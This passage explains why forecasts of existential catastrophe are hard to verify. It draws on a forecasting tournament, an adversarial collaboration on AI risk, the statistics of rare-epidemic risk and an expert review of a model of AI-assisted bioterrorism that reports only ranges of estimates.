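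The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so participants didn't know about the progress since. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examined the disagreement further, using 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 concerned about it, whom the institute recruited in 2023. Because the institute chose them for their strong disagreement, the project can help explain the two views but can't show how common each is. The project also used a broader definition of existential catastrophe, which included very low well-being as well as extinction, so its probabilities aren't directly comparable with the tournament's.

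Even the epidemic forecasts are almost impossible to check against events. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%. Someone who initially thought these two risk figures equally likely to be right would need to see about 190 consecutive years without an epidemic to consider the lower figure ten times as likely as the higher one. Forecasters can build a good record on elections and wars, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to unprecedented events such as human extinction.

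*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how quickly uncertainty grows even for epidemics. Six experts and five superforecasters each spent about five hours reviewing Righetti's model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. Their estimates of the number of people able to make a suitable virus spanned roughly a factor of 10, while those for the annual chance of an epidemic spanned a factor of 100 and those for expected deaths a factor of 1,000. They had read Righetti's own estimates first, which probably drew their answers closer together.

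To forecast extinction, experts must also guess whether an attacker would keep adapting, whether isolated groups would survive and whether those groups could rebuild. If they are forecasting how much a safeguard would reduce that risk, they must also guess how well it would work against an attacker that nobody has yet faced.
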